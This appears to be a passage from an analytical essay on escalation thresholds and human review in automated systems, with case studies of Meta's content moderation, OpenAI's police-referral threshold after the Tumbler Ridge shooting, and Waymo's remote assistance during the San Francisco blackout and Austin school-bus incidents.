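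The formula omits incentives, authority and accountability. A moderator paid by the post has a reason to decide quickly, and a manager responsible for advertisers has a reason to keep them happy. The specialist may be able to call the police, while the contract moderator can only remove the post or leave it up. Two reviewers with the same error rates and fees are interchangeable in the formula, even if one must explain the decision to the user and the other works under a confidentiality agreement in another country. A company could account for any of these differences by adding to the fee, but it would then have to decide how much an explanation, for example, is worth.

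### From the classifier to the appeal

Meta runs one of the largest systems of this kind. It told the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds to review its moderation decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board noted in 2022 that even 99 percent accuracy would result in a million mistakes a day.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example publishes her former partner's threat on a platform like this to warn others. A classifier may remove the screenshot automatically or, if it is less sure, put it in a queue for human review. Software may then take it out of the queue before a reviewer sees it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes language models that do this when they are highly confident that a post doesn't violate the rules, so that reviewers can concentrate on more likely violations.

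A frontline reviewer, often employed by an outside contractor, comes next. The platform's rules may well contain an exception for people who repeat a threat in order to condemn it, but the exception only helps the woman if her post reaches someone allowed to apply it. According to the Oversight Board, ordinary users' posts were much less likely than those of certain favoured users to reach reviewers who could apply Meta's full range of rules, including exceptions and context-dependent provisions. If the frontline reviewer removes the screenshot, she can appeal, and if the appeal fails she can ask the Oversight Board to take the case, which it does for very few people. Each step brings in someone with more discretion, but she has to know she can appeal and still care about the result when it arrives.

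### Extra review for favoured users

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta kept lists of politicians, celebrities, business partners and others whose posts received additional human review before removal. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) gives the purpose as preventing over-enforcement, the removal of posts that break no rule. The Wall Street Journal revealed much more about the programme that year. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the newspaper's account of a confidential 2019 company review, which concluded that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences".

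The Oversight Board reported in December 2022 that when Meta's first check found that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed up until an extra review was finished. The review took more than five days on average, and the programme had a backlog because Meta selected more posts than its reviewers could handle. Meta would usually have removed the same post at once if an ordinary user had written it. The lists therefore changed two settings of the escalation policy. Listed users got a reviewer with more discretion and a fallback that kept their posts up during the days when a post attracts most of its viewers.

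A reasonable argument for treating some speakers differently is that mistakes about their posts can do more harm. If Meta wrongly deletes a newspaper's report about a war, millions of readers lose it, which is worse than deleting one person's joke and justifies a more thorough check. The Board accepted that some expression should have priority but objected to how Meta chose the speakers. It found that the programme seemed built more around business concerns than human rights. Meta had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to join. Wider reach also doesn't justify leaving a post visible for five days after a first check has found it seriously harmful, because a well-known person's threats reach more people too.

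Meta did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. In the formula's terms, it accepted a higher fee for some reviewers without knowing their error rate. This makes the programme hard to defend even on Meta's own grounds.

The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta publish the criteria for the lists and let people apply, publicly mark the accounts of some protected users, review speech that matters for human rights in a separate queue from business partners' content, and hide highly harmful posts during the extra review. Meta renamed its list-based review "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review" in April 2024.

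### Meta's higher bar for removal

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta would also stop searching for less severe violations and wait for users to report them. Zuckerberg was unusually open about the downside, calling the change "a tradeoff" and admitting that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The announcement does well on three of the four questions in the standard for a stated trade-off, since it is public, has an owner and names both sides of the exchange. But Zuckerberg gave no figure for the old or new threshold, and users who expected to see more abuse had no obvious way to dispute the change.

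Waiting for reports also shifts the first part of the work to the person who receives a bullying comment, who has to read it, recognise the violation and report it before a reviewer sees it. People who are used to abuse, or afraid of the commenter, may not report it.

Meta estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it estimates that it then halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, Meta's measure of prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent of content for bullying and harassment on Facebook. For violent and graphic content, it rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta calls both increases small. The second is small in absolute terms, but it means 29 to 50 percent more graphic content. Meta attributes the increase in graphic content partly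 to more people sharing such material and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

Mistakes may also have halved partly because Meta removed less content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. If one in ten removals is wrong, halving the removals halves the mistakes with no gain in accuracy. These removal figures cover a different period from the reported drop in mistakes and are not limited to the United States, and Meta also changed its definition of hateful conduct, so they cannot show how much of the drop came from removing less. Knowing the share of removals that were mistaken, as well as the number, would show whether accuracy improved.

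Reactions differed according to which mistake people feared more. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition of how many errors automated flagging caused, citing the heavy censoring of LGBTQ+ content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

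At the same time, the company made a less conspicuous change, requiring several layers of review before some removals, which works like another threshold. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts. If two reviewers must agree before a post comes down, and their mistakes are independent, they remove 81 percent of violations and only 0.25 percent of harmless posts. If a post comes down even when they disagree, the same two reviewers remove 99 percent of violations and almost 10 percent of harmless posts.

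### How capacity sets the threshold

On a large platform, the number of reviewers often determines the threshold for review, although discussions of thresholds tend to assume that somebody picks the threshold first and then finds enough reviewers. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and its reviewers can check 20,000 of them, or 2 percent. A program estimates the chance that each post breaks the rules, removes the near-certain violations, and sends the rest for review, highest scores first, until the reviewers have no time left. On an ordinary day, 8,000 posts score between 40 and 95 percent, 12,000 between 20 and 40, 20,000 between 10 and 20, and 30,000 between 5 and 10.

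| Posts that reviewers can take | Lowest score that gets a review | Implied ratio of a missed violation to a review |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (0.8%) | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20,000 (2%) | 20% | 5 |
| 40,000 (4%) | 10% | 10 |
| 70,000 (7%) | 5% | 20 |

The last column assumes perfect reviewers and a well-calibrated program, as the basic rule does. If the company can review 2 percent of posts, the cut-off is 20 percent because the top 2 percent of posts score at least that high. Nobody needs to have decided that a missed violation is five times as bad as a review. To treat a missed violation as ten times as bad, the company would have to double its capacity. At 40 seconds per post, one person reviews 720 posts in an eight-hour shift, so this would take about 28 more reviewers each day. If the posts scoring between 10 and 20 percent average 15 percent, the new reviewers would find about 3,000 more violations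 a day. Whoever approves or refuses the budget for those reviewers makes the value trade-off, probably in a meeting about costs.

Real platforms review a far smaller share. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer worked 20 full shifts a month at 40 seconds per post, together they could review about one post in 280.

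Lykouris and Weng criticise the common practice of escalating everything between two fixed thresholds. The numbers of posts and available reviewers vary, so a fixed band produces a long queue at some hours and idle reviewers at others. It can also select the wrong posts. In their model, a post that stays up does harm, or some good, for every hour that people view it. The program can use only the post's type and the distribution of harm and benefit within that type, while a reviewer sees the post's actual harm or benefit. For each new post, their algorithm calculates the expected loss from relying on the program's best guess for as long as the post would attract viewers. It multiplies this loss by an adjustable weight and escalates the post if the result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting.

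A small example shows the difference. Suppose people view a post for 24 hours, and let the weight be 1.

- **An insult.** Half of these posts do 1 unit of harm an hour and half do 1 unit of good. Leaving them up and removing them both lose 0.5 an hour on average, or 12 over the day.
- **A post giving a child's whereabouts.** One in ten does 20 units of harm an hour and the others do 1 unit of good. Leaving them up loses 2 an hour on average and removing them loses 0.9, so the program's best guess is removal, with a loss of 21.6 over the day.

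The harm and good of the insults cancel out, so they fall in the middle of any band for doubtful posts. The posts about children lean clearly towards removal, so a narrow band would leave them to the program, even though a reviewer can prevent a greater loss on them. If 15 posts of each kind are waiting, the algorithm escalates a post about a child and decides on an insult itself. If only 10 of each are waiting, it escalates both.

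In Lykouris and Weng's simulations, this works substantially better than rules that ignore the queue. But, as in Wang and Rachev's model, the treatment of a post depends on the length of the queue, which makes the policy harder for users to understand. The company could still publish the weight and the values it assigns to each kind of harm, which are the numbers worth debating. The assumption that reviewers always discover the truth is also optimistic, given that they have 40 seconds per post.

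Lykouris and Weng identify another problem with having few reviewers. The program learns only from posts that a person has reviewed, so if it never escalates a certain kind of post, it can't correct its mistakes about that kind. Their solution is to move posts whose labels would most improve the program to the front of the queue, with at most one such post there at a time. Other posts then wait slightly longer for the benefit of future users.

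### Fewer people to escalate to

Meta has been reducing its use of human reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that it would use AI more widely and rely less on outside contractors for enforcement. It wrote that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders constantly change tactics. In June the Financial Times reported that AI already did about half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to raise this to at least 90 percent by the end of the year. Accounts of the plan's scope differ. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as covering virtually all decisions about posts and ads, while *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) limits it to specific content formats.

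By November, employees were telling the Guardian that "skeleton teams" moderated the platforms and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also complained that the AI handles nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations.

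Both sides could be right. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 posts are easy and 100 are hard. Human reviewers get 5 percent of the easy posts and 15 percent of the hard ones wrong, which makes 60 mistakes. The AI gets 3 percent of the easy posts and 25 percent of the hard ones wrong, which makes 52. The AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but two-thirds more on the hard posts. Giving the easy posts to the AI and the hard ones to people would work best, with 42 mistakes, but it requires a system that can identify the hard posts and enough reviewers who know the language. Meta's average doesn't show whether the company still has enough of those reviewers.

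### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, limits companies' choice of who decides. Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, and to decide those complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The smallest companies are exempt.

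The rule guarantees some human involvement only after someone complains, so a platform can still fully automate the original decision. "Supervision" is also vague. A qualified employee who oversees a thousand automated rulings an hour and can only stop the process would be doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the law, but it would not give the woman with the screenshot a person who considers her reasons.

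The Act also requires companies to publish regular transparency reports. These must explain how the company uses automation, estimate the automation's error rate, and state how many complaints the company received and how often it reversed its decisions. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, which is the most useful figure for anyone who suspects that capacity determines the threshold. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, on ChatGPT's search function, follows templates that the European Commission issued to make companies comparable. Companies do not have to publish the threshold, the time spent per case or the fallback. A report can therefore show that a platform overturned 30 percent of the removals people complained about without showing what would have prevented the mistaken removals.

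### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and the case went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to law enforcement. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account, which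 its system for detecting returning offenders had missed.

By then the company was already revising its criteria. O'Leary wrote that it had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before. The new criteria are more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The letter doesn't date the change, so some of it may have come before the shooting.

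If O'Leary's account is complete, the reviewers judged that the conversations showed a violation serious enough for a ban, but no plan that was both credible and imminent. The threshold already ruled out calling the police for anything less than such a plan. Comparing the old and new criteria shows this effect unusually clearly, because the conversations are the same and only the rule has changed. More careful reviewers would probably have reached the same decision if they had applied the old rule correctly.

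However, OpenAI said this about the account when it already knew what the user had done, and warning signs are easier to see in a file once it has been linked to eight deaths. A fairer test would give reviewers the file without the name, mixed with a few hundred other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025, and count how many they would refer under the new criteria. The new threshold would look like a clear improvement if reviewers referred this account and ten others, but not if they referred most of the accounts, since it would then catch this case mainly by being so broad.

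British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it. If the allegation is true, the people who read the conversations thought either that the conversations met the threshold or that the threshold was wrong, but the decision belonged to executives who had the company's reputation and growth to consider. The formula for several experts would have shown only that the case went to a person.

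The conversations might show which account is more plausible, but the attorney general complained that the company would not give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI had reasons beyond its own convenience for a strict rule. SeekYourSounds reports that the company said it avoids over-enforcement because a police visit, for example, can be distressing. People also tell a chatbot things they would never post in public. The Logic says the Canadian government must work out how to prevent violence while protecting privacy and civil liberties, when the material is much more intimate than what social media contains.

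The rarity of attackers makes this worse. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, its operator reports 20 of the 50 and 500 people who mean no harm. Under a looser rule, it reports 30 of the 50 and 20,000 others. Each additional attacker reported means police attention for 1,950 more innocent people. They might include a crime novelist, a teenager with a morbid sense of humour, and a patient who has finally talked about their intrusive violent thoughts. If such people learn that a conversation can bring the police to their door, some will stop talking, and nobody will be able to calm them down or direct them to help. Officers who follow up thousands of false alarms also have less time for real threats. In *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), cybersecurity law expert Emily Laidlaw told Canadian Press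 that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

Because the numbers are invented, this argument cannot show that the old threshold was right. Someone thinking of eight deaths may well accept 1,950 unnecessary enquiries, especially if most are just a phone call. The argument does show that "when in doubt, report" imposes a heavy burden, and that most of the people who would bear it are hard to see, whereas everyone hears about the victims of a missed attack.

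It also matters that OpenAI's rule gave reviewers only two options, closing the account and informing the police. Closing the account did not prevent the user from having another, and it ended the company's view of that conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, and cases that suggest serious harm get a more thorough investigation with structured criteria and, for difficult ones, outside experts. The company may also notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. A wider range of responses makes the trade-off less severe, because a doubtful case no longer has to end in either a police visit or nothing.

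Users can appeal a ban under this system, but potential targets of an attack cannot appeal a decision not to report the threat because they don't know about the decision.

### Referral figures and the new Canadian bill

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Regular reports are due from early 2027. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company did not break down the figure, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Two hundred referrals could mean that the new criteria are still strict or ten times looser than the old ones. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed, how many they banned without a referral, and how often the police found a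 real danger.

OpenAI already publishes more about its reports of child sexual exploitation than about its referrals to law enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as those referrals. The two counts are not comparable as measures of danger. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, so Congress has settled much of the threshold for those reports, whereas OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence.

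Canadians disagree about who should set the threshold for reporting users to the police. After the shooting, 620 CKRM reported that British Columbia's premier supported a consistent national threshold for AI companies. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged the government to include chatbots in its planned online safety law immediately, while *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) opposed using that law for them. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that it would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new duties on online services, including chatbots. But the bill as introduced had no requirement to report violent content to the police, as the province's attorney general complained in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety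 bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The province is also asking the court in San Francisco to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If it succeeds, an American judge may help decide when OpenAI tells the Canadian police about a Canadian user.

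## Setting time limits and fallbacks in automated driving

A doubtful post can wait a day for a reviewer, but a car at motorway speed covers 36 metres every second. Its designers have to decide how long a person gets to respond and what the car does if nobody responds in time. Both decisions depend heavily on where that person is. In a private car with automated driving, the system hands control to someone behind the wheel. A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends a question to a remote assistant, possibly on another continent, and drives on by itself once it has an answer.

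### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver looks away. When the system reaches a limit, it must warn the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't react, the car starts a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes fairly gently to a standstill. Unless the car has a severe fault, it must wait at least ten seconds after the warning begins before starting this manoeuvre. If the system can foresee the limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must warn the driver early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds. If a danger appears too suddenly for these steps, the system must brake by itself.

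At 60 km/h, the regulation's original top speed, a car travels 167 metres during the ten-second warning and another 35 while braking at the regulation's target rate, about 200 metres in all. A 2022 amendment allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which the same warning and braking rate require about 520 metres.

Drivers in experiments usually respond much faster than that. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds after the warning to make their first action. The averages for different test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they had a phone or tablet in their hands and faster when they had already practised a takeover or the situation was urgent. Conditions with a long average also had a wide spread, so the average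 doesn't show how much time the slowest drivers need.

Drivers also need longer to drive well again than to grab the wheel. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022) confirms that doing something else beforehand can make takeovers later and worse. So although an alert driver can easily grab the wheel within ten seconds, that is a short time for someone who has been watching a film and has to work out why the car issued the request.

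With a longer limit, the car would have to detect trouble from further away, where it is more often mistaken. It would therefore send more unnecessary warnings, and drivers might begin to ignore them. A shorter limit would leave more cars standing on motorways because their drivers were slow to respond. The regulation settles this trade-off by setting the same limit for every driver, and that limit is at least public.

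### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict her path, classifying her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It registered that a collision was likely 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay to stop the car braking for false alarms, so the software took no action during that second, and the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

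Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and watch the road, and relied on that person to brake during the delay. The operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people in this position can act like a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash and absorb the impact to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers.

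The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, since the operator's job was to watch the road continuously, whether or not a warning sounded. But it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The warning was worthless as an escalation because nobody can do anything useful in 0.2 seconds. Uber's one-second delay reduced needless stops but made the car brake later, which made sense only if the operator never looked away.

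### Asking someone in an office

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has no one in the driver's seat to warn. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote assistants answer specific questions from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car.

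Under this arrangement, no one has to take over the driving in a hurry. The car can stop, send a request for help and wait, which seems safe if someone answers soon and the car isn't in anyone's way.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, as human drivers are supposed to, but the cars sometimes ask an assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

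They worked again for the first few hours. As the outage continued into the evening, the cars reached more dark signals and sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many of them also waited at junctions for a reply.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused cars with stops. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in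 total.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

The city could not reach the company either. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie then phoned Waymo's chief executive and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately. Waymo suspended its service and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

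Waymo's representatives told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the company had not done so sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. The decision favoured passengers over the people behind the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper admitted at the same hearing that "we did not perform well".

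Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems right, because each car did what its designers intended when it was unsure, and the trouble came from hundreds doing so at once. A month earlier, Waymo (2025) had announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme against the industry's best practices.

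### How a queue of cars builds up

Such a system can fail suddenly, as a calculation using Waymo's figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars shows. The other numbers are invented. If each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants can answer 140 a minute. When every car asks for help once an hour, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute and no car waits. When every car asks once every 20 minutes, the fleet sends 150 a minute, and the queue at first grows by ten cars a minute.

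The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send exactly 140 requests a minute. The table shows where that happens.

| Each car asks after driving for | Requests a minute if all cars are moving | Cars stopped at any moment | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | 25 | 30 seconds |
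| 20 minutes | 150 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |

The cars need help twice as often in the last row as in the row before it, and eight times as many of them stand still. To prevent a queue in the worst case, the company would need about 143 assistants, of whom only 25 would be busy on an ordinary day. Capacity sets the threshold much as it does in content moderation, but here each waiting case is a car stopped in the road.

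A local emergency is enough to overload the assistants. If 800 of the cars are in a blackout and the other 2,200 ask for help once an hour as usual, the assistants fall behind once each of the 800 asks about every seven minutes. Cars in Phoenix would then wait longer because of a blackout in San Francisco, unless the company sorted requests by urgency or place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the industry is bad at such sorting. Smith points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so assistants might have had to free certain cars before others could move, which is hard if the software treats each car's request separately.

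The queue also changes the right threshold. Suppose wrongly crossing a junction is 1,000 times as bad as a 30-second wait. By the basic rule for thresholds, with a perfect assistant, the car should ask whenever it is less than 99.9 percent sure. If the wait is 11 minutes and its harm rises in proportion, a wrong crossing is only about 45 times as bad as asking, and the car should ask when it is less than 97.8 percent sure. A company that keeps the threshold at 99.9 percent throughout a blackout is in effect treating each minute of blocked traffic as far less important than it did the day before.

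### What counts as a safe stop

When an automated car can't continue, it ends up in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which means it has stopped, is stable, and is less likely to crash than if it had carried on. The definition comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated driving into levels, and it doesn't specify how low the risk has to be or where the car should stop.

Smith has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum. At level 4, which Waymo claims, a car must deal with its own failures, while at level 3 it may depend on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The label matters to regulators and customers, but whose risk the definition reduces matters more. A stopped robotaxi may keep its passenger very safe while seriously endangering someone in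 an ambulance behind it.

A car waiting at a dark signal has few alternatives, and each one puts the cost on somebody.

| If no assistant answers | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Wait in the lane | People in the traffic behind, including patients and firefighters |
| Pull over before the junction | The passenger, who is stranded, and anyone who needs the kerb |
| Cross as at a four-way stop | Anyone at the junction whom the car misjudges |

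Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no assistant responds, one of Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That is better than stopping in a lane, but a city street full of parked cars has no hard shoulder. Smith also raises the possibility of a power cut bringing down the mobile networks, in which case no car could ask for help and the fallback would decide every hard case in the city.

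### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since chosen the option in the third row of the table for large outages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, ABC7, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain, who said the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency.

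The change is probably an improvement, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals that day. But it removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary, and the company's account of the blackout includes no estimate of how much riskier the unchecked crossings are. If the checks seldom caught a mistake, they were wasting the assistants' time even before the blackout. If they often did, removing them means fewer blocked ambulances but more mistakes at junctions. Waymo must have records of how often an assistant told a car not to cross, and publishing them would show which is true.

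The company has been reluctant to publish such information. At the hearing, its representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there were per remote operator, or when the company would have enough capacity to answer faster. The refusal on staffing is odd, because Waymo had published its number of assistants two weeks before, and dividing the fleet by that number gives one assistant for every 43 cars. In January, according to The Voice of San Francisco, the company had also claimed that the number of stops was a trade secret, and a judge had reprimanded it for refusing to disclose it.

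### One wrong answer in Austin

In the blackout, answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an assistant answered in time and got it wrong.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

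This was a real query by Chiodo and colleagues' definition, because the answer changed what the car did. But it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" didn't reveal which one the assistant was denying. If the car had asked only whether the vehicle was a school bus, a "No" about a large yellow vehicle with stop arms would have been easier to recognise as a mistake.

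The assistant was asked for a fact, but the car used the answer as permission to go. An assistant asked to confirm a detail about flashing lights may answer less carefully than one asked to decide whether to drive past children. Habit may also play a part, as it can for anyone who confirms a machine's guesses all day. Other drivers were also ignoring the bus, which could have made passing seem allowed. The NTSB has not determined why the assistant said "No", and the picture on the assistant's screen may have been poor.

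The design also gave a single answer a lot of influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car estimated a 90 percent chance that a school bus was loading and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance is still 32 percent, and an independent "No" from a second assistant would lower it only to 2.4 percent. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should go only when the chance is below 0.1 percent. On these figures, the car should have stayed where it was until it could see that the stop arms had folded in. A mistaken "Yes" would have delayed the car, which was empty, by perhaps a minute.

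### The school bus problem without an assistant

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, at first without an assistant's involvement. Waymo explained how this happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. It had designed the cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. After a software update in the autumn of 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. The software ranked keeping clear of priority vehicles above staying still for children, which nobody would have chosen if the ranking had been stated explicitly.

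Waymo changed the ranking in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The January incident happened after that fix. Austin's school district had meanwhile asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied or planned to. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it had not complied. Pausing service for a few hours a day would have meant giving up some rides, but no one in Michigan would have had to judge a flashing light remotely.

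Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses to begin with. Koopman roughly estimates that they broke the law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Both claims are hard to check, because most reports come from Austin, where the buses have cameras that record offenders. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

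Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had completed the fix. The NTSB is still investigating, and Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding.

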